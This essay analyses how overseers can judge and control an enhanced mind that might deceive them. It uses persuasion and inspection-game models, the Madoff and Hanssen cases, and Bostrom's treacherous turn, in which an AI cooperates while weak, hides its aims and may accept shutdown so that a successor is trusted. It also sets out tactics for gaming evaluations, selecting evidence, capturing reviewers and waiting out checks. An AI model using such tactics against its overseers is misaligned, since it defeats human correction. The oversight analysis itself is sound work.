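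Frankel and Kartik define gaming ability to include willingness to cheat, skill at manipulation and how much the person stands to gain. Less trustworthy people are probably more willing to cheat, so trustworthiness and gaming ability may be negatively correlated. If the correlation were −0.5 and the two varied equally, average trustworthiness would be the same at every score when *m* × *β* reached 2. Above that level, people with higher scores would be less trustworthy on average. The same reversal occurred in the earlier calculation when 98% of untrustworthy candidates passed.

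Frankel and Kartik recommend that the decision-maker commit in advance to relying on the score less than seems sensible. In their example, someone who ignored manipulation would set *β* at 1. Someone who kept adjusting *β* to match the data would settle at 0.7, because the value that best fit the data would then be the one already in use. But the best choice is about 0.6, because people then manipulate less and the score becomes more informative. If gaming ability and trustworthiness are unrelated, moving from 0.7 to 0.6 in this example reduces the average squared error by about 9%. The gain is modest, and to get it the panel has to keep to 0.6 after the scores come in, even though giving them more weight would then look more accurate.

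If a panel reviewing an enhanced mind relied less on the score, even an excellent result would earn the candidate only a little more power. The panel has little freedom to do this when it is choosing someone to run a dangerous project and can't grant the job in part. Sharing the results more widely could make the review less informative. *Muddled Information* shows that when more observers can see what someone does, those who were already watching may learn less from it. A candidate who knows that every future employer will read her interview has more reason to polish each answer.

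The model does not apply to every test. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same exam either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. Raising the stakes widened the gap between richer and poorer students, as one would expect if richer students paid for more preparation. But it also made the scores better predictors of how students would do at university. Perhaps the ability to prepare for an exam also helps students with a degree, in which case "gaming" the exam gives useful information about how they will do.

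Overseers may get a similar benefit, depending on what they want to predict. A candidate who prepares brilliantly for her review will probably also run a laboratory well, but there is no obvious reason she would be less likely to misuse it.

### Believing one's own account

A liar's words contradict what she knows, and most tests of sincerity look for signs of that conflict, such as hesitation, strain or a slip. If she has come to believe her account, there is no conflict to detect. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that humans evolved the capacity for self-deception because people who don't know they are deceiving others are less likely to give themselves away. He later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel.

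This might happen slowly for the candidate. She starts by telling people that she wants the laboratory in order to prevent accidents. She repeats it, gets approval for it, reads about accidents so she can discuss them, and after some years remembers it as the reason she applied. If a panel then asks whether she is sincere, she can truthfully say yes, and even a perfect brain-based lie detector would confirm that she believes it.

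The panel needs to know whether her conduct has changed along with her belief. If she now stops work when there is a risk of an accident, even when doing so reduces her control, the motive she presented has become real and the panel has little reason to object. But the old wish may still guide her choices, with the new belief serving only to explain them. She might then remove one check after another, sincerely convinced each time that safety required it. She would pass a test of sincerity in both cases.

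The experiment by Wright and colleagues offers some evidence against the idea that self-deception makes people more convincing. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about self-deception were less credible, with a correlation of about 0.26, and felt less confident when lying. The result is weak, however, because the researchers tested 20 correlations between five traits and four measures of performance and found two that were significant, when one would be expected by chance.

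The experiment also did not test Trivers's idea. The questionnaire measured a general habit of self-deception, and the participants were following on-screen instructions to lie, so they all knew their statements were false. A fair test would have to give people time and a reason to believe something untrue about themselves, and then measure whether others found them more convincing than people just pretending.

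It is also unclear whether enhancement would make self-deception easier. A more intelligent person can find better arguments for what she already wants to believe. But Yudkowsky and Soares hope that augmented researchers would notice their own rationalising, and someone who did that reliably would find it hard to lose track of her real motives. An emulation might be able to deceive itself more directly, by editing its own memories or getting someone else to edit them. This would not take years of repetition, and it might leave a record that overseers could look for.

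### Honest candidates tailor too

An honest enhanced candidate also has good reason to choose her words for the panel. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, untrained judges mistook 39% of true statements for lies. The analysis also found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so caring about the job puts an honest candidate at a disadvantage. If she can predict which of her true motives will sound false, it makes sense for her not to lead with those.

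Her real reasons may also be hard to explain. Suppose she wants the post because she has noticed a weakness in the current design that would take the panel a year to understand. If she tries to describe it, the panel may decide she is obsessive, or that she is hiding something behind technical language. So she says she wants to prevent accidents, which is the same answer the candidate who wants control gives. Her answer is true and is what the panel hoped to hear, but it leaves out almost everything she thinks about.

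The two answers differ in what they leave out. If the panel learned about the design flaw, it would probably think more of the honest candidate. If it learned about the wish for control, it would reject the other candidate. But the panel can apply this test only when it already knows what a candidate left out.

Likewise, in Frankel and Kartik's formula, the amount by which a candidate inflates her score depends on the stakes and her gaming ability, not on her trustworthiness. A perfectly trustworthy candidate with high gaming ability therefore inflates her score more than a less trustworthy one with low gaming ability. Signs of inflation would count against her only if, across the whole pool, candidates with more gaming ability tended to be less trustworthy.

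A panel that notices a candidate tailoring their motives should therefore change its opinion of them only slightly. Suppose that one candidate in ten is untrustworthy, and that 90% of untrustworthy candidates tailor their motives, as do 70% of honest ones. Noticing the tailoring then raises the probability that a candidate is untrustworthy from 10% to 12.5%. Among enhanced candidates, both rates of tailoring would probably be higher, because nearly all of them could see what the panel wanted. If the rates were 99% and 95%, the probability would rise only to 10.4%.

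If the panel rejected everyone who tailors their answers, then on the first set of figures it would turn away 630 honest people out of 1,000 candidates in order to exclude 90 untrustworthy ones. Only ten of the remaining 280 would be untrustworthy, but that improvement would disappear once candidates learned of the rule and began to prepare answers that sounded unprepared.

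## Managing overseers over years

Once the panel appoints the candidate, she has more ways to influence it. As director of the laboratory, she writes many of the reports her overseers read, proposes the studies that test her work, and advises them on problems they don't understand. She can also wait, since overseers who refuse her sole control in her first year may offer it in her sixth if nothing has gone wrong.

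### Choosing what the overseers will see

Someone who chooses the evidence can benefit even when the person judging it is perfectly rational and knows what they are doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both believe a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result.

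Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then thinks an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and in the model she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

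She reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her more accurate. Without it she would wrongly acquit 30 guilty people, and with it she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times out of 100 either way.

Bayes' rule limits how far the prosecutor can go. Averaged over all the possible results, the judge's belief in guilt must still be 30%. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 50%, so she can convict at most 30/50, or 60%, of defendants. When the starting belief is lower than the required one, the general rule is:

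highest possible approval rate = starting belief / required belief

The same rule applies to a director who asks for sole control of her laboratory and designs the study meant to show she deserves it. Suppose, as before, that one person in ten in her position is untrustworthy, so the overseers start 90% confident that she is trustworthy. The table shows the most that such people could achieve by designing the evidence.

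| Confidence the overseers require | Requests approved, out of 1,000 | Untrustworthy people approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 909 | 9 |
| 95% | 947 | 47 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 |

If a study revealed everything, the overseers would approve the 900 trustworthy people and nobody else. In the bottom row, the overseers need no study because they are already confident enough.

In the model, the prosecutor commits to reporting whatever the investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if he may withhold results, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify anything he tells her. They also prove that a persuader who can't commit never gains more than one who can. So 60% is the most that any form of communication could achieve with this judge. A director could exceed the limit by falsifying results, but only if her overseers underestimated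 how likely she was to do so.

The prosecutor must also control all the evidence, and Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that an unexpected witness could appear. The judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts, so even weak independent evidence of innocence would change her verdict. A persuader who expected such a witness would have to make her more certain of guilt than a conviction requires, which would reduce the gain.

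Understanding the judge matters most for setting that margin. Robertson studies a judge who considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor still benefits, but only if he doesn't underestimate how much she dislikes convicting the innocent. In the original example, if the judge needed to be 60% sure to convict, an investigation designed for a 50% judge would produce no convictions. One designed for a 60% judge would produce 50 in 100, and would also work on the more lenient judge. Knowing the lenient judge's exact threshold therefore adds ten convictions in 100 to the 50 that a cautious prosecutor gets without special insight.

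Past verdicts alone may not provide that knowledge. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If the court convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the guilty share could be as low as 20%, with half of those convicted guilty and everyone acquitted innocent, or almost 70%, with everyone convicted and nearly half of those acquitted guilty. An outsider would need the case files to narrow this range, but a director who works with her overseers every week can ask them what worried them about the last case.

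### Changing the overseers' starting point

The prosecutor has to accept the judge's starting belief and her standard of proof. A director with several years can try to change both.

The director can raise the overseers' starting belief that she is trustworthy by being reliable on small matters. She returns unspent money, reports her own minor mistakes and warns the overseers about a problem that embarrasses her. An honest director does these things, but a patient dishonest one might too. If a dishonest director values each small dishonest gain at 1 and sole control at 100, and passes up one small gain a year for ten years, she gives up 10 to get 100. Her record then looks the same as an honest person's, and the overseers have learned only that she isn't impulsive. They would learn more from how she behaved when a betrayal would have gained her about as much as it would now, but there may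 never have been such an occasion.

As an enhanced director becomes harder to replace, her overseers need less confidence in her to justify keeping her. Suppose that keeping her in charge brings a benefit of 1 if she is trustworthy and a harm of 9 if she isn't, and that replacing her would do no harm. The overseers should keep her only if they are at least 90% confident that she is trustworthy. Some years later, nobody else understands the systems she has built, and removing her would do a harm of 4. The overseers should then keep her if they are at least 50% confident, even though they are no more sure of her honesty than before. She need not have deceived anyone to bring this about. An honest director who did excellent work would make her overseers just as dependent, so they can't treat dependence as a warning sign.

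The overseers may also ask her to help write the criteria, because few people know the field as well as she does. She could argue, perhaps correctly, that a 95% standard delays valuable work. If they lower it to 90%, every untrustworthy person in the table passes, whereas fewer than half would have passed at 95%, even with the best-designed study.

Influence over appointments can be just as valuable. If each of three reviewers has an even chance of supporting her, she wins a majority half the time. With one certain supporter on the panel she wins 75% of the time, and with two she always wins. She might get supporters onto the panel by recommending able people who share her views, which honest directors also do.

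Overseers can cope with some captured reviewers if they know roughly how many there are. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official body that sometimes publishes its own report and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, and readers can't tell which. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people under review are untrustworthy, that independent reviewers never make a mistake, and that captured ones pass everybody. If one review in ten is captured, 10 of the 910 people who pass are untrustworthy, or 1.1%. If eight in ten are captured, 80 of the 980 who pass are untrustworthy, or 8.2%. Overseers who still believed that only one review in ten was captured would trust a pass far too much.

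Too much capture can defeat its own purpose if people know about it. If the prosecutor in the courtroom example dictated more than three reports in seven, the judge would be right to ignore every incriminating report, even if all the reports the prosecutor didn't dictate were perfectly honest. A director would have to hide the capture from her overseers if she wanted to capture more reviewers than they would tolerate.

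### Madoff and his examiners

Bernard Madoff was a New York financier who claimed to earn steady profits for his clients but was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received six substantive complaints about his business between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the agency's inspector general. The SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations of his investment business, but none of them uncovered the scheme.

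The most detailed warnings came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst with no connection to Madoff's firm. He sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly consistent returns and an unrealistic volume of trades in options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price). He called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

Kotz's oral evidence, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), describes how Madoff made himself the examiners' only contact and sat with junior staff for hours. He dropped names, told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman, and became aggressive when they asked for material he didn't want to provide. He also steered them towards front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just before carrying out his customers'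 orders. This was a plausible offence to look for, and it drew their attention away from whether he was trading at all.

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other. When one team was ready to confront him about inconsistencies, he told them he had already given the material to their colleagues. Kotz said the examiners were embarrassed, and that it is hard to keep up momentum when the person you are examining seems to know more than you do. Madoff later testified to the agency's enforcement staff without a lawyer. He was trying to look like a man with nothing to hide, according to CBS News' *Madoff Thought SEC Was in the Dark*, which draws on a summary of a prison interview with him.

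Each SEC review that failed to catch Madoff also helped him reassure investors. Kotz found that when potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them the SEC had already examined him. One sophisticated hedge-fund investor who had read Markopolos's complaint told Kotz that it made him sure there was no Ponzi scheme, because the SEC would have looked at the complaint carefully and found the scheme if it existed.

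The SEC's neglect was more basic. Its staff never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 they wanted records held by the Depository Trust Company, a clearing house that tracks who owns which shares, but they got them from Madoff. In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. In the other, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The assistant director who received the reply did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it.

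Nobody on the SEC enforcement team in the Madoff case had ever investigated a Ponzi scheme. Supervisors cared about the number of examinations completed and moved staff to other work when the allotted time ran out. One of the main examiners was later promoted for his work on the case, according to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Cooley.

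Madoff didn't predict his overseers well, since he didn't expect the SEC to be so careless. According to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*, he thought it was "game over" when SEC staff could have checked his trades with the clearing house, and he was astonished when they didn't follow up. Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot* quotes him as saying that he "got away lucky" in one investigation. He may have enjoyed belittling the people who failed to catch him, but the unsent letter and the ignored reply support his account.

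His reputation did cause some of the neglect. He told Kotz that he had "too much credibility" with officials at the SEC's headquarters, according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station. Cooley adds that enforcement staff doubted the complaints partly because he didn't fit their profile of a Ponzi operator. He had also served on SEC advisory committees, which might have given him influence over rules and criteria. Kotz investigated and found no sign that senior officials had interfered or that any examiner had an improper connection with him.

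On balance, the SEC's neglect mattered more than Madoff's skill. Kotz concluded that a proper check at any time from 1992 onwards could have uncovered the scheme. Nothing Madoff told the examiners could have changed the clearing house's records, so his skill was enough only because nobody looked at those records. The failure seems a little worse in hindsight than it was, since the SEC was receiving more than 700,000 tips and complaints a year. But its Boston office had recognised that Markopolos's complaint was serious and sent it to New York with a personal recommendation. Several private firms had also decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents.

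An enhanced Madoff would probably have noticed that a false trade leaves a gap in somebody else's records. He might have chosen a deception that left no such gap, such as slightly biased advice about which of two research projects was safer.

### Hanssen inside the FBI

Robert Hanssen was himself an overseer. He worked in FBI counterintelligence, whose job includes catching foreign spies, and he sold secrets to Moscow during three periods between 1979 and 2001. In a 2003 review of the case, the Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that Hanssen went undetected for so long mainly because of serious weaknesses in the bureau's internal security, not because he was exceptionally clever.

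He did benefit from knowing how the FBI looked for spies. He hid his name from his Russian handlers so that a defector could not easily identify him. He also searched the bureau's computerised case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. These searches took little insight into his colleagues' minds, because his job let him read what they had written.

The FBI's neglect was at least as striking as the SEC's. It never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or required him to provide a detailed account of his finances. For years its investigators were convinced that the spy worked at the CIA, and they pursued an innocent CIA officer. Hanssen was also reckless. In 1993 he approached a Russian officer in person and told him that he worked for the FBI. The Russians complained to the American government, but the resulting inquiry failed to identify him. The FBI caught him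 after it obtained material from Russian intelligence files, which he could neither search nor change.

The Hanssen case is relevant to enhanced minds mainly because of his access. An adviser trusted with the overseers' files, methods and list of suspects needs far less skill at predicting what they will do. The FBI could have limited this advantage without understanding Hanssen any better, for instance by monitoring his searches.

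### Whether abler people persuade more

Intelligence made only a small difference in the lying experiments described earlier. But the participants made single statements to strangers, so the result is a poor guide to an adviser whom overseers have known for years. Over years, memory, patience and useful advice might matter more than a convincing manner, and more intelligent people may at least remember more and give better advice.

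Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the possible danger that an early group of enhanced people might be especially good at wrongly persuading society to let them pursue dangerous research. But it also suggests that changing people's minds takes time, legwork and kinds of empathy that are not closely tied to IQ. People have to think through an unfamiliar idea at their own speed. If an overseer needs a year to accept a new policy, even a very fast emulation may not be able to speed up her decision.

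AI systems have made much larger experiments on persuasion possible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or giving it personal information about the listener generally made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results don't show how persuasion would grow with human intelligence, because model size isn't equivalent to IQ and a model can produce dozens of factual claims in seconds, which no human speaker can do. The participants also had only one short conversation with a machine, about opinions they didn't have to act on, whereas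 overseers would be dealing with a colleague, could check her claims, and would have to answer for their decisions.

The courtroom model gives another reason to doubt that persuasive power grows without limit. Even a perfect persuader can't get a conviction rate above 60% from a rational judge who knows how the investigation was designed. Greater ability would help more against real overseers, who sometimes forget who designed a study or count the same reassurance twice because two people repeated it.

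### Relying on someone nobody can follow

If enhanced people came to do most of a society's research and much of its most valuable work, everyone else would soon depend on their decisions. Removing enhanced people from their roles would then do the kind of harm that removing a single director does, but across a whole class, so overseers would have to tolerate more doubt about all of them. Benson-Tilsen adds that society might be overconfident in them. This could easily happen, since people who had been right about many difficult things would seem to deserve trust on the next one.

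One reply is that societies already rely on experts whose work most people can't follow. Patients don't understand their surgeon's reasoning, and passengers can't check an aircraft's design. This generally works well, but it depends on people being able to see many of the results, and on other experts who understand the work and can challenge it. A hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients die, and another surgeon can review the cases.

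Madoff's clients seemed to have both protections. They could see their results, but only on statements that Madoff had written. Markopolos and other experts saw through him, but the SEC's enforcement staff discounted Markopolos, partly because he was not an insider and partly because they thought he wanted a reward. So expert critics protect people only if the overseers listen to them and the results come from a source that the expert being overseen doesn't control.

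An enhanced director might have no critics of equal ability, except other enhanced people with similar interests. But some false claims leave simple traces that a less intelligent person can find if she knows the subject and has the authority to ask for the records. Markopolos, for example, did not have to be cleverer than Madoff to see that no real investment rises as smoothly as Madoff's fund appeared to.

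Overseers can rely less on results when the first failure could be a catastrophe. If an enhanced chemist designs a better battery, her overseers can test thousands of copies before anybody depends on one. They can't test a plan for controlling a superintelligence that way if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first attempt has to work. The comparison with ordinary experts is therefore reassuring about most of what enhanced people might do, but not about the work Yudkowsky and Soares most want them to do.

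A good record in one kind of work is also weak evidence of good advice on another. A laboratory director may produce excellent batteries, but that is no reason to let her choose her own reviewers. Overseers could keep using her research while getting advice on supervision from someone else. That person would probably know less about the laboratory, so the overseers would have to accept some worse decisions in return for independent advice.

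## Checks that do not require understanding the mind being checked

An outside adviser may be unable to follow an enhanced director's reasoning, but he can still notice when he can't explain her conduct. Without knowing what she wants, he can also help the overseers make cheating risky for her or limit her power to do harm.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

In the ultimatum game described earlier, the receiver decided that the sender was random and never checked how well that explanation fitted the offers. Alon and colleagues have the receiver apply a typicality test and a reward test to each type of sender on its list after every round, although it still can't represent a sender that is modelling it.

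The typicality test compares the sender's offers with those that a given type would make. Sometimes the receiver can do this by counting. A random sender should make each of the eleven possible offers about 9% of the time, so the receiver can rule that type out if the real shares are too far from 9%. Counting doesn't work for threshold senders, whose offers depend on the receiver's earlier replies. The receiver instead simulates many games and compresses each list of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. It rules the type out if the real list shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones. Repetitive lists shrink the most, so this method also exposes a supposedly random sender that keeps making the same low offer.

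In the reward test, the receiver compares its total income with what it would have earned from each type of sender in simulated games. A random sender gives away half the money on average, or about 6 units over 12 rounds if the receiver accepts every offer. If the receiver tolerated only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles, the range would be about 5.4 to 6.6 units. The deceiver in the original game gave away only about 1.8 to 3.6. The test is hard to evade because any extra money the deceiver takes lowers the receiver's total, even if the deceiver disguises the pattern of its offers.

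The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test in any round. When no types are left, it concludes that it is facing something it can't model. It stops looking for the best reply and refuses every offer until the game ends, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Both sides then earn nothing more. The threat works because the deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusals and has a reason to avoid them.

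Alon and colleagues use a different response in the game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A row player who notices that it is outmatched switches to the row whose worst result is least bad. The deeper column player had been winning 2 points a round by seeing through the row player's bluff. After the switch, the column player can get at most 0, and neither player gains from the other.

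Markopolos made a similar check by hand on Madoff's reported returns.

### What the deceiver can still do

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiving sender knows exactly how both tests work. It still pretends to be random, but now it must vary its offers and give away nearly as much as a random sender would. With one pair of settings, the ratio of its income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

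The deceptive sender with the low threshold kept up its disguise as long as that was profitable, then set off the alarm and ended the game. The other, which wanted to keep more than half the money, played only when the tests were lenient, because stricter ones would have forced it to give away too much.

The defence reduces the damage but doesn't make the deceiver reveal what it is, and it even encourages the deceiver to learn a better disguise. Alon and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once people use it for control. With some settings, the receiver's income from the low-threshold sender fell by more than half, and no setting was best against every kind of sender.

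Strict settings also penalise a sender that really is random, because short random records often contain odd patterns. Such a sender would break a rule against making any offer more than twice in twelve rounds about three times in four. A rule that allowed each offer up to three times would still catch about one random sender in five. The threat can't improve the behaviour of a sender that ignores replies, so the receiver just loses money it could have accepted.

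### Honest people who look strange

An honest enhanced director could easily set off the same kind of alarm, because nobody has seen how such a person normally behaves. She might spend a year on a problem that seems pointless or abandon a successful design overnight. Alon and colleagues point out that even unexpected generosity would count as an anomaly in their system.

Suppose that one director in ten is untrustworthy, and that the alarm goes off for 80% of the untrustworthy directors and 60% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 directors, it would go off for 80 untrustworthy ones and 540 honest ones, so an alarm would raise the probability that a director is untrustworthy only from 10% to 12.9%. Overseers who dismissed everyone who set it off would lose more than half of the honest directors.

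An alarm this weak can justify a closer look but not a punishment. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the behaviour fits. Overseers could then respond in proportion, perhaps by asking for invoices after a strange purchase, although a mild response also deters less.

The reward test would probably suit overseers better than the typicality test. They can notice that money is missing, that a promised shipment never arrived, or that another laboratory can't reproduce a result without knowing how an honest genius behaves. But the test finds only losses they know how to measure, so it may miss slightly biased advice.

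### Inspections nobody can foresee

Overseers can inspect at random instead of waiting for something to look wrong, and game theorists have worked out how often they need to inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to look, each without seeing the other's choice.

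Suppose the director gains *g* from a violation that nobody finds, and suffers a penalty *L* if an inspector finds it. Inspectors check a share *p* of her acts, and each check has a probability *d* of finding a violation. Her average gain from a violation is then:

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *L*

She gains nothing by obeying, so the inspections deter her if this average is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition:

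*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the violation is worth 1 and the penalty is 4, *pd* must reach 0.2. With a penalty of 9, it only has to reach 0.1.

| Chance that a check finds the violation (*d*) | Share of acts to inspect, penalty 4 | Share of acts to inspect, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | No share is enough | 100% |

These figures assume that the director can't tell which acts inspectors will check. If they came every fourth week, they would inspect 25% of the time, but she could safely cheat in the other three weeks. If they drew lots each week, she would know only that the chance was 25%, even with a perfect model of their minds. They have to draw actual lots, because people who try to choose randomly in their heads fall into habits. The overseers also have to keep the result from her, since a train ticket booked in advance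 could give an inspection away.

Randomness stops a director from foreseeing when a check will come, but it doesn't make her any worse at passing one. Skill at passing checks lowers *d*, the chance of discovery. If she can reduce it from 0.8 to 0.1, then even inspecting everything she does would no longer deter her in the example with a penalty of 4.

Both effects appeared in a field experiment in Chile, where the government bans the sale of hake every September while the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, arranged for inspectors to visit some groups of markets on a regular timetable and others on varying days. The inspectors could impose a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings for a stallholder. Undercover shoppers tried to buy hake. Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling it by about 19 percentage points. The 6-point reduction from predictable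 visits could have been due to chance.

Stallholders also learned how to pass inspections. Some hid the hake in a cooler. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was old stock from August, which inspectors were less likely to punish. Enforcement reduced open sales of fresh hake by about 18 points but sales of any kind by only 13, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

Extra visits may have helped the stallholders. Frequent inspections reduced sales by 7 points and less frequent ones by 16. That difference isn't statistically clear, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that stallholders who received more visits learned the inspectors' weaknesses sooner.

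An enhanced director would probably learn her overseers' methods faster than a fishmonger would. They could slow her down by changing their methods and keeping some in reserve. They could also check records she cannot alter, as the SEC should have done with Madoff.

### Whether inspectors will keep inspecting

Inspections cost money and usually find nothing, so inspectors are tempted to do fewer of them. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a version in which the inspector pays a cost for every inspection and earns a reward for every violation found. At the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the rate of violations is:

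violation rate = cost of an inspection / reward for finding a violation

If an inspection costs 1 and finding a violation is worth 10, people break the rule 10% of the time. At any lower rate, inspectors would have no reason to inspect and would stop until violations rose again. This rate doesn't depend on the penalty, so a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute this argument to Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice. They add that Pradiptyo, using mostly British evidence, also found that more severe punishment makes enforcement less likely.

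Overseers can avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy that he is bound to follow. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If he can commit to a suitable random strategy, the person under inspection obeys the rules while any inspections remain. But if she can count his visits, she knows when he has used the last one. An overseer with a yearly budget should therefore keep the number of inspections secret, or decide at random each week whether to inspect and fund however many inspections result.

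### Threats that overseers would rather not carry out

The receiver in Alon and colleagues' simulation carries out its threat because its program requires it to. But human overseers decide whether to punish a violation after it has happened, when punishment can no longer prevent it. If closing the laboratory would harm them five times as much as the violation did, they may well prefer a warning. A director who predicts this won't take the threat very seriously.

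Suppose she expects the overseers to undo any violation they find, but to impose the penalty of 4 only one time in four. The average penalty is then 1, and *pd* must reach 0.5 instead of 0.2. With a detection rate of 0.8, the overseers would have to inspect 62.5% of her acts instead of 25%. With a detection rate of 0.2, even inspecting every act would not be enough.

A smaller penalty can work better if the director is sure she will suffer it. If a penalty of 2 is certain to be imposed, *pd* needs to reach only one third. The overseers might cut her budget, which would hurt them less than closing the laboratory. They could also make the penalty automatic, or leave the decision to somebody who doesn't benefit from her work. An automatic penalty would also fall on honest directors after false alarms, which is a good reason to reserve it for clear breaches, such as an unapproved payment, and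 not use it for behaviour that merely looks odd.

### Behaving well until checks no longer matter

Even a credible penalty deters only if somebody can still impose it once the violation is found. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before it defeats the agreement's purpose. An auditor may have months to discover a theft, but if a director could release a dangerous system in ten minutes, an inspector who arrived the next morning would be too late to prevent the harm and might no longer be able to punish her.

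The gain from a violation may also be too large for the penalty to deter it. If a violation is worth 1,000 to the director and the penalty is 4, *pd* has to exceed 99.6%. A patient dishonest director could therefore obey every rule until breaking one gave her lasting control.

Nick Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong. Its developers see it become safer as it becomes more capable, and reasonably conclude that the trend will continue. Bostrom warns that once the AI is smart, making it smarter makes it more dangerous.

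LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains the change in terms that apply to people too. An agent that can't take what it wants by force does better by trading and cooperating, and if it can't resist its operators, it also has reason to stay on good terms with them. Both reasons disappear when the agent becomes powerful enough. The turn therefore doesn't require a long-standing plot, since a director might cooperate sincerely for ten years and only then notice that she no longer needs anyone's consent.

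Bostrom also considers an AI that might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with the same goals. It might even fail in a way that made them trust the successor more. This is far-fetched for an enhanced person, who has only one life. It is easier to imagine with emulations, since one copy could confess to a minor fault and accept deletion so that the operators would trust the other copies.

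Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects that this reasoning makes good behaviour almost worthless as evidence. He compares the reasoning to some theologians' answer to why God permits suffering, which is that humans can't know God's reasons. If a machine can hide its intelligence, he argues, we would have to wonder whether a self-driving car was already biding its time. He thinks this might show that Bostrom's idea is absurd and needs revising, but that if the idea is right, people should worry about AI even more than Bostrom does.

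As Danaher reads him, Bostrom doesn't mean the argument to apply to ordinary human friends, because an AI could keep up a deception for much longer than a typical person. An enhanced person falls between the two. She might be very patient, but she will age, and she lives among people who see her when she is tired or angry. An emulation might be able to wait much longer.

Good behaviour is still evidence of trustworthiness, but only up to a limit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 directors are untrustworthy, and half of those would give themselves away within five years. Of the 950 directors with clean records after five years, 50 are untrustworthy, so the risk has fallen from 10% to 5.3%. If those 50 are waiting for an opportunity that hasn't come, another twenty years of good behaviour won't reduce the risk further. A staged temptation might reveal more, but a director could recognise it as fake, although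 operators could try more convincing fakes on an emulation.

### Limiting power instead of judging motives

The treacherous turn depends on the director becoming strong enough to ignore her overseers. If they can keep her below that point, they don't have to know whether she is waiting to reach it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog post about Bostrom's book, distinguishes two ways to make a powerful AI safe. Motivation selection aims to give it harmless motives, while capability control limits what it can do whatever its motives are. One form of motivation selection the post lists is augmentation, which starts with a mind whose motives seem acceptable and makes it more intelligent. Choosing a decent person and enhancing her therefore relies on her motives, and any limits on her power have to be added separately.

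Such limits reduce *g*, the gain from a violation, in the inspection formula. Suppose the overseers cap the director's spending so that her maximum gain from cheating falls from 1 to 0.25, while the penalty stays at 4. The required value of *pd* then falls from 20% to about 6%. Even if each check has only a one in ten chance of finding a violation, inspectors can deter her by checking 59% of her acts, whereas before the cap, checking every act would not have been enough.

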